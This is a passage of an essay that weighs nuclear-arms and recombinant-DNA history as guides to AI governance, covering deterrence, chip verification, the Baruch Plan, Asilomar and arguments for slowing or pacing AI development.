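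The biggest problem with this kind of deterrence is that it depends on knowing how close a rival is to superintelligence, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues. Satellites can detect a missile launch, but a data centre running an intelligence recursion may look from the outside just like one training an ordinary model. A state could therefore attack a country that was not about to dominate anyone, or wait so long that it loses the chance to strike. Even METR's estimates of the acceleration at Anthropic varied widely, and a foreign intelligence agency would often have less information.

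Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their transparency proposals would reduce the problem. They are right that states would be tempted to sabotage each other even without MAIM. But a policy of threatening sabotage makes peace depend more on judgments that states are badly placed to make, at least until verification works.

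It is also unclear whether the threat would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a state that gives up its project loses much the same thing as a state whose project is sabotaged. Let $W$ be the value of winning, $p$ the chance that sabotage succeeds, and $C$ any cost of sabotage beyond the loss of the project. If stopping is worth zero, racing is worthwhile whenever

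$$(1-p)\,W > p\,C$$

If $C$ is zero, this holds for any $p$ below 1, so a state should race unless sabotage is certain to work. If $W$ is 100 and $C$ is 10, sabotage deters only if it has more than a 91% chance of success. Under MAD, $C$ is the destruction of the country, and even a small chance of that is enough to deter. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful if it forced a state determined to race to spend heavily on protection, or steered it away from the riskiest methods. They hope to delay a dangerous project for some years rather than prevent it permanently.

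They also concede that the comparison with MAD is mostly a teaching device. MAD relies on retaliation, whereas MAIM relies on striking first, which they compare with American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. The relevant history is therefore the mixed record of preventive attacks on nuclear programmes, rather than the absence of nuclear war under MAD. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq started a larger and more secret weapons programme.

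MAIM also requires states to leave their projects somewhat vulnerable to sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, states could deter each other only by threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues also want companies to secure their model weights so that terrorists can't steal them. The two aims are partly compatible, since a company can guard its weights without burying its power supply, but some protections against thieves would also keep out a rival's saboteurs.

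*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also starts from what stabilised the nuclear rivalry, but it draws nearly the opposite lesson and recommends making the AI ecosystem more resilient. Both positions have Cold War precedents. The superpowers protected their missiles in silos and submarines so that neither would feel pressure to fire first, while a 1972 treaty kept their cities largely undefended. Which precedent applies to AI depends on whether a data centre is more like a missile or a city.

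### Inspectors and chips

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested in 2023 that an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could oversee AI. The IAEA's inspectors check that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

The case for nuclear controls is stronger than their reputation suggests. Vermeer recalls that President Kennedy feared 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten states have ever acquired them, and one of those, South Africa, gave them up. Vermeer also notes that Atoms for Peace, the American initiative of the 1950s to spread civilian nuclear technology, probably accelerated proliferation as well as producing much of the system that now limits it. That is a caution for "Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe under which states would regulate advanced AI, share its benefits and withhold key inputs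 from states that don't join.

Inspectors can monitor nuclear weapons programs because a bomb needs a scarce material. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as the amount at which it can't rule out a bomb, and enriching that much takes a large and expensive plant. The closest equivalent for AI is the advanced chip. A few companies make these chips, and the largest models need huge numbers of them. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track the chips much as they track fissile material. Hatz also cites a 2023 study of arms control in which Mauricio Baker argues that verification for AI could be about as manageable as it has been for nuclear weapons if states focus on hardware and prepare the methods early.

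Supporters of the comparison between chips and uranium acknowledge some of its limits. Sastry and colleagues (2024), whose work Hatz reviews, note that chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive, and that releasing a model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel. An agency could account for every chip used in training and still have no control over copies of the finished model.

Another difference is that physics fixes the amount of uranium a bomb needs, while better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given level of AI. Suppose some dangerous ability initially takes 10,000 chips, and a treaty requires inspections of sites with more than that. If the number needed halves each year, about 310 chips would be enough after five years, and the treaty would miss most of the sites that had them. The agency would have to keep lowering its threshold and inspect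 more and more sites that are doing nothing dangerous.

Vermeer sensibly argues that the nuclear model may suit AI that poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that inspectors can monitor. These criteria fit the training of the largest models fairly well, but they fit a small model that anyone can download much less well.

### The Baruch Plan

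In 1946 the United States offered to give up the atomic bomb. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which a government committee wrote that spring, proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and run all the dangerous stages of nuclear work. The committee doubted that inspection alone would be enough, because if states could run enrichment plants for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to guess at their intentions. Under the proposal, any national enrichment plant would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

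Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented an amended version to the United Nations in June. It added punishments for violators, which no state could veto, and let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the existing bombs destroyed first. It abstained when a UN commission voted on the plan in December, and the talks produced no agreement.

The order of events was a serious problem because the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and halt its own project while the United States still had bombs. If the arrangement had then collapsed, the Soviets would have lost years of work while the Americans kept their weapons.

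Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) blame the Baruch Plan's failure on growing Cold War tension, concerns about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic political manoeuvring. They also think secrecy could harm AI policy by damaging deliberation inside organisations and the trust that cooperation needs. But they find hope in the episode, because it shows that a crisis can make radical options politically possible for a few years. Between 1944 and 1951, powerful people seriously considered proposals that would normally have seemed naive, including giving up a monopoly on the world's most powerful weapon.

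Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), whose study Hatz also covers, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to lock in American dominance. They expect the same reaction to any AI agreement that preserves one country's lead. They contrast the plan with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which became possible once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. They think a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would look like.

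These conclusions are compatible, but neither establishes whether a fairer plan would have worked. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, months before the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, and may have been determined to have one whatever the United States offered. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that it is hard to learn from one case.

Fairness may also be harder to arrange for AI. A freeze on training new models would leave the leader with the best existing ones. In 1946 the United States could at least have handed over its bombs for others to count, but a company that deletes a model's weights can't easily prove it has kept no copy. The atomic proposals also came after Hiroshima had shown everyone what the weapon did, while several works in Hatz's review point out that there is no such consensus about AI's dangers.

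### When similarity matters

Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language work, then followed up the reference lists. To be included, a work had to be mainly about AI risk or governance, draw explicitly on the nuclear domain and make recommendations. The 43 works cover four problem areas: the early development of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

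They say both technologies are potentially transformative, have civilian and military uses, came from scientific breakthroughs and matter greatly to states. Both could also cause harm on a global scale. The main differences are that AI is software, is developing faster, comes mostly from private companies and is harder to monitor, and that people disagree about its risks.

Hatz rejects the common criticism that such differences are a reason to drop the comparison, because researchers use it in ways that don't need a close match. They borrow concepts from nuclear strategy, such as deterrence and stability, to describe competition between states. They also draw warnings from nuclear history about what may fail, and they can discuss ambitious proposals more easily because serious people once made similar ones.

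This defence is mostly right, but it does not cover copying an institution, which needs a closer match. Hatz doesn't claim that it does, and notes that most analyses of an "IAEA for AI" stress the limits of the IAEA model and that many authors prefer to combine functions from several existing bodies.

Even the looser uses of the analogy need some similarity between nuclear weapons and AI. The Baruch Plan's failure is a warning about AI treaties only if its causes also apply to AI. Deterrence is a useful concept only if the threat would change a rival's decision, which is the weak point of MAIM. Using the analogy to make bold proposals easier to discuss requires the least similarity, but it also provides the least evidence. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report shows that officials once took international ownership seriously, but not that it would have worked. The Manhattan Project also makes bold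 proposals for racing easier to discuss.

Hatz's review left out works that discuss the analogy without engaging enough with a nuclear case, and works that make no recommendations for AI, so it is less likely to include authors who think the comparison is useless. The review is good evidence of how researchers use nuclear history, but weaker evidence of whether the lessons they draw are correct.

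### Command, safety and survival

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing have had too little scrutiny in comparisons between nuclear weapons and AI. Gibbons compares the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, with the heads of AI companies, who decide whether to release models that could eventually contribute to harm on a huge scale. Gibbons thinks the comparison is a useful reminder of the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. But a launch kills directly and within the hour, while a released model does harm later, through what many people choose to do with it. Requiring a second person to approve a release would help with a company head's haste or bad judgment, but would do little about misuse afterwards.

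Nuclear power may be a better guide to AI safety than nuclear weapons. Hatz finds the research on domestic regulation fairly optimistic. One proposal would make AI developers show that certain risks stay below a set level, as nuclear operators must. Regulators could easily copy this rule, but compliance would be hard to measure. Engineers can estimate how often a reactor's pumps and valves fail, but nobody has a comparably reliable way to estimate how often an AI system will do something catastrophic. Still, a national regulator can start without a treaty. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is the harder and more urgent task, as it was with nuclear weapons.

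Gibbons concludes that the US government needs time and space to deal with the threats from advanced AI. A second Manhattan Project would make that harder, since its purpose would be speed.

The historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, an issue of his Chartbook newsletter, objects to the comparison's emotional effect. He argues that people compare AI to past dangers that ended tolerably well. The arms race was managed and the West won the Cold War, so comparing AI to the arms race implies that AI will turn out all right too. Talk of the Manhattan Project also tends to leave out Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

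The absence of nuclear war so far is weak evidence that the danger was small. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% in every year since the Soviet test of 1949, the world would have had a 46% chance of getting through the 77 years to 2026 without one. At 2% a year, the chance would still have been 21%. The Cold War therefore doesn't show that humanity is good at managing this sort of risk.

However, Tooze's complaint fits the Manhattan Project better than it fits nuclear weapons in general. Many people who compare AI with nuclear war mean to alarm, including the researchers and executives who signed a 2023 statement putting the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, raises the opposite concern, that equating AI with a sudden nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the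 arms race so dangerous.

Tooze is more persuasive about the financial consequences of stopping. He repeats a colleague's point that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. AI development now supports the share prices and debts of some of the world's largest companies, so a government trying to stop it would face losses that Roosevelt did not have to consider.

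## Recombinant DNA and the record of technological restraint

In July 1974 a group of leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments, and all of them complied. The moratorium has become a standard example of technological restraint, which means delaying, limiting or giving up a technology that some actor had a strong incentive to pursue. People who want to slow AI down cite it along with dozens of other cases, while those who think slowing AI is hopeless usually reply that the atomic bomb was still built.

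### From the moratorium to the guidelines

In 1972 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and his colleagues joined DNA from a virus that causes cancer in animals to DNA from the bacterium *E. coli*. They planned to put the new molecule into living bacteria, but Berg put the experiment on hold after another scientist, Robert Pollack, told him it was dangerous because *E. coli* lives in the human intestine. A year later Herbert Boyer described a much easier method that could join DNA from any two organisms. Scientists who heard his talk voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks. The Academy set up a committee under Berg, which called for the moratorium.

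Some researchers thought the caution was excessive. At an earlier meeting on tumour viruses, Francis Black of Yale argued that precautions would delay the fight against cancer and that scientists should accept some risk, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

The moratorium was meant to allow time for a conference, which took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. The organisers doubted that it would reach any consensus. On the last evening, a law professor frightened many of the participants by explaining what might happen to scientists and their institutions if the research hurt someone. The next day, the participants voted overwhelmingly for recommendations that let the research resume. Riskier experiments would need stricter precautions, including special laboratories and bacteria bred to die outside them, and a few experiments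 would not go ahead.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of this research, issued guidelines based on these recommendations on 23 June 1976. The guidelines bound NIH laboratories, grantees and contractors (NIH, 1976), and companies followed them voluntarily. The NIH loosened the rules as researchers gained experience. In January 1980 it relaxed the physical precautions for some experiments with one strain of *E. coli*. The Congressional Research Service (1982) reported that about 80% of studies used this strain. By 1995, good high schools were teaching recombinant DNA experiments.

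### Did Asilomar make anyone safer?

*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) finds that the scientists achieved nearly all their immediate aims but probably averted no disaster, because the dangers turned out to be close to non-existent. Experts still disagree about whether the scientists should have known this at the time. The clearest benefit was better safety practice in laboratories generally.

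Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists can pause promising work for seven months without a law requiring it. It is much weaker evidence that their precautions would have contained a real danger. The supposedly feeble bacteria, for example, were hardier than their designers believed.

Grace also gives an example that matters a lot for AI, in which dangerous organisms escape about once a month and better procedures halve the rate. If each escape causes a stomach ache, the procedures halve the harm, but if the first escape destroys civilisation, they only delay that by about a month.

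Several things made restraint easier in 1974 than it would be for AI. The field was small, one agency funded most of it, and few companies were involved. The risks came from experiments that researchers were about to do, and some of the best scientists in the field led the response. Even so, Grace found that researchers tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were not. Many also wanted to regulate themselves mainly to avoid being regulated by others.

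Aidinoff and Kaiser argue in *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, that the scientists' self-policing was only a small part of what happened. On the evening the NIH released its guidelines, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on whether Harvard and MIT should do this research in the city. A local review board then met in public twice a week through the autumn, under threat of a complete ban if it failed to agree on rules. The resulting ordinance of February 1977 added a biohazards committee and regular inspections to the federal rules. Other towns held similar debates, and Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

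Aidinoff and Kaiser conclude that self-policing is never enough and that oversight must include people outside the research community. The Cambridge case supports their view on public trust, and it shows that strict local rules need not drive an industry away. It can't show that the extra rules made anyone safer, for the same reason that Asilomar can't. Voluntary restraint stopped the work everywhere within weeks, which the city could not have done.

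### Grace's case for slowing AI

Seven years later, *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) used Asilomar as one example in a much broader argument. Grace was writing for people who already feared that AI might kill everyone. Many of them had spent years on the extremely ambitious project of making superhuman AI safe, yet dismissed slowing AI down as unrealistic, which she thought was a double standard. Her tentative view was that slowing AI was probably a good idea, and that people should at least think hard about it before ruling it out.

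She used "slowing down" to mean reducing the general speed of AI progress, moving effort from riskier work to safer work, or halting some kinds of work until there was strong reason to think them safe.

She first argues that restraint is common. She lists valuable technologies that she thinks safety or ethical concerns have held back, including nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering, and the cloning and genetic modification of humans. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Economic incentives can also be surprisingly weak even when nobody opposes a technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

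She also argues that coordination doesn't require a world government. Almost everyone avoids eating sand because they know it is a bad idea, and avoids wearing Victorian clothes in the street because it would look odd. Countries with quite different cultures have avoided human cloning without first negotiating a treaty. If AI is dangerous to whoever builds it, good information might achieve much of the necessary coordination, and similar local rules could achieve more. She guessed, admittedly without much evidence, that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would produce a decent slowdown.

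The sand example depends on people agreeing about the danger, and they don't agree about the danger of AI. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance of catastrophe and a fortune to be made has a much stronger incentive to proceed than someone deciding whether to eat a plate of sand.

### Is it an arms race?

The most common objection is that if careful developers slow down, careless ones will win. Grace replies with a simple game. Building AI costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. With no risk of disaster, each player does better by building whatever the other does, which is the usual picture of an arms race. She then adds a chance that everyone loses 10 units if anybody builds. When that chance is 50%, a player's expected payoffs are:

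| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Build | −1 | −6 |

Now each player's best choice is to do whatever the rival does. Both prefer the outcome in which neither builds, and neither would gain by building alone.

Whether a player should build depends on $p$, the chance of disaster. If the rival holds back, building yields $9-20p$, which is worse than holding back once $p$ is above 45%. If the rival builds, building yields $-1-10p$ and holding back yields $-10$, so building is better until $p$ reaches 90%. Players should therefore always build below 45%, match their rival between 45% and 90%, and never build above 90%.

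Grace stresses that the numbers are made up. The most important one is probably the loss from disaster, since extinction is surely worse than losing a race. If that loss is 100 units instead of 10, the payoff from building alone is $9-110p$, and the lower threshold falls from 45% to about 8%. Mutual restraint can then be stable at a risk that many AI researchers consider realistic. But each side has to believe that the other is holding back, which again raises the problem of monitoring data centres. A player who puts the risk at 2% will also still build.

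The other main objection is that a huge effort might delay AI by only a couple of years. Grace answers that even that could matter a lot. Safety research would continue, relations between governments might improve, and public opinion can shift very quickly, as it did in February 2020. She also suspects that regulation and public distaste often delay technologies for much longer than that.

Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, agreed with many of Grace's points but thought the title didn't match the content. Commenting on peterhartree's forum post of the essay (2022), he defined slowing AI as reducing the rate at which its peak or average capabilities improve. He argued that many of Grace's suggestions, such as raising the alarm or agreeing on best practices, would not necessarily do this, and that many were already happening. His criticism is fair, because the feasibility of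 a mild safety measure is little evidence about whether anyone can slow the growth of capabilities.

He also argued that companies could release models more cautiously without slowing research much, because cheaper computing and better algorithms did not depend heavily on sales of the most powerful systems. He expected that this might change, and it probably has, given how fast AI revenue has grown since. Limits on what companies may sell would therefore be more likely to slow AI development now.

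A later objection comes from people who broadly accept Grace's argument. They think technological progress has done so much good that stopping any technology requires an unusually strong reason, such as the risk of extinction. But complaints about lost jobs, copyright and disinformation win more support, and similar complaints could be made against many useful technologies. A campaign built on these complaints might slow AI while making people worse at judging which technologies to slow.

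### The technologies nobody built

A few months before Grace, Maas made a related historical argument in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on the legal site Verfassungsblog. He distinguishes delays from deliberate decisions to abandon a technology. Some delays had little to do with caution. Weavers worked for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, and English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them.

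Cases of deliberate restraint are more relevant. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust" weapons. Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. A Soviet committee cancelled an early version of the internet. In the early 1990s the American military ended its programme to build machines that think and moved the money to more practical computing. The reasons included treaties, fear of the risks, cost and bureaucratic infighting.

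Maas thinks people underestimate how common technological restraint is. They remember the weapons that states built and the treaties that failed, but weapons that were never built get little attention and may not have been recorded at all. People also tend to assume in hindsight that an abandoned technology would never have worked.

These are good reasons to expect more cases of restraint than most people can name. But Maas collected his cases because they ended in restraint, so they can't provide a base rate. Some of his cases, such as the shuttle, also fit the definition of restraint badly, because people can't resist a technology that nobody has thought of.

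Past technologies were easier to abandon when they took a long time to develop, had an uncertain payoff and earned nothing along the way. It also helped if a single institution controlled the work or if the public disliked it. Maas judged that these features were weak or absent for AI, and he doesn't claim that the record makes restraint likely there. AI now earns revenue during development, because companies sell each model while they develop the next.

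### How strong were the temptations?

AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, has looked for cases in which the incentive was clearly large. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives estimates for the three it has investigated:

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering to limit warming | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed even the experiments |
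| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition, political decisions and memorable accidents |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1,000,000 lives for COVID-19 | Ethics boards, which take the blame for harm but get little credit for benefits |

The ranges are wide, and AI Impacts' own accounts don't quite agree. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* says that limits on nuclear power have sometimes cost tens of billions of dollars a year. For the vaccine trials, it mentions only "many thousands" of lives.

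That second account is more useful for understanding how restraint works. Safety rules raised the cost of building American nuclear plants about tenfold, and with fewer plants under construction, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. Opponents of geoengineering say that nobody has shown it to be safe, but their opposition prevents the research that might show this. Scientific taboos can also depend on very few people. When the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years.

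AI Impacts says its biggest doubt is about who would have received the money. A cooler planet benefits everyone, so no company could have collected most of the trillions it would be worth. The financial incentive in these cases may have been nearer $10 billion than $1 trillion. AI companies can charge for their product, so their incentive is stronger relative to the total value at stake.

Partial restraint may also reduce risk less for AI than for nuclear power. Two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so a country that builds half as many removes about half the danger. If a single AI system could cause a global catastrophe, building half as many systems would reduce the danger by much less.

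### Counting programmes or counting technologies

The abandonment rate for nuclear weapons depends on whether one counts programmes or technologies. Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and nine states have nuclear weapons today. If each programme belonged to a different state, the abandonment rate is between $(31-9)/31$, or 71%, and $(38-9)/38$, or 76%, which is an impressive record of restraint. If one counts technologies, the rate is zero, because the only case is the atomic bomb and it was built.

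The first count is the right one if harm grows with the number of owners, as it probably does for nuclear weapons. But if the first dangerous AI is enough to cause the harm, preventing it requires every developer to give up trying to build one. If each of ten developers independently has a 75% chance of giving up, the chance that all ten do is $0.75^{10}$, or about 6%. For a 50% chance that nobody builds it, each would need about a 93% chance of giving up.

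Developers don't decide independently, and a shared scare or a treaty could stop them all at once, which would make universal restraint more likely than 6%. But the nuclear record may overstate how likely developers are to show restraint, because several states gave up their programmes while protected by an ally's bombs, and that protection would not have existed if nobody had built the bomb.

Restraint can delay a dangerous system even if only some developers take part. If twelve developers each have a 5% chance per year of building one, the first arrives after about 20 months on average. If nine of them stop trying, the average wait rises to almost seven years. Grace thinks this sort of delay is worth having. In practice the wait would be shorter, because better algorithms and cheaper chips would keep raising the chance that one of the remaining three succeeds.

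### Is the path already fixed?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, reject most of this record. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and they argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. Their main evidence is that inventors often reach the same result independently. An American and a Frenchman both discovered the modern way to smelt aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for two inventors of the telephone filed papers on the same day. The Aztecs and the Spanish, whose civilisations developed separately, both had irrigation, currency and professional armies.

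They think nuclear power is a poor test of restraint because countries that gave it up could burn coal or gas instead. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, and many states built them. They accept that human cloning looks like a real counterexample, but argue that it would take decades or centuries to give a country much advantage and has been feasible for only about one generation. They conclude that nobody can permanently prevent a technology that brings quick and overwhelming advantages, and that AI able to replace human workers would bring them.

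Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, objects that this conclusion is much narrower than the original claim. He also calls the conclusion unfalsifiable, since its defenders can say of any undeveloped technology that its advantages must have been too small or too slow. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport, so even a useful and familiar invention can go unused. Governments can also create substitutes. They subsidised renewable energy for years before it could compete with fossil fuels, which it now can. Drago wants developers to do the same for AI that assists workers instead of replacing them, which is what his own company works on.

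Drago is right that the claim is now narrower, but it is still fairly plausible, and it can be tested if people agree in advance on how large and fast an advantage has to be. His best point is about renewable energy, because it uses Mechanize's own argument to support restraint. If restraint is easier when a substitute exists, building the substitute first is a way to make restraint possible. It is much less clear that AI assistants could remain a competitive substitute for AI that does the whole job.

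The dispute matters less to Grace's argument than it seems, because Barnett and colleagues concede that delay may be possible, and delay is mostly what she asks for. Simultaneous invention shows that one inventor who holds back changes little, but it doesn't show the same for a group of developers who all hold back, or for a government that makes them.

### The 2026 calls to pace AI

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. Amodei opposes a general pause, but his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed laws that would require outside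 testing and let the government block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The dismissal that Grace complained about in 2022 is therefore much harder to find, at least in the companies that matter most. Prominent people in AI are also now asking for restraint, which narrows one of the differences she saw in 2015 between AI and recombinant DNA.

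Her guess about the ten laboratory leaders looks worse so far. Several of them now say they want a slower pace, but the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic was still under way in October, a month after Amodei's call. Berg's committee asked for a halt and got one, whereas the AI leaders are asking for rules that would bind their rivals too. Players in the middle range of Grace's game, who hold back only if the others do, would behave this way. So would companies that wanted rules that hurt smaller competitors. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture".

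The proposed waiting period would count as slowing AI even by Brundage's strict definition, though it is far shorter than the couple of years that Grace hoped a huge effort might gain. Its value would depend on how much testers can learn about a model in 60 to 90 days, and on whether anyone can stop the model's release or further use if the testers find something bad.
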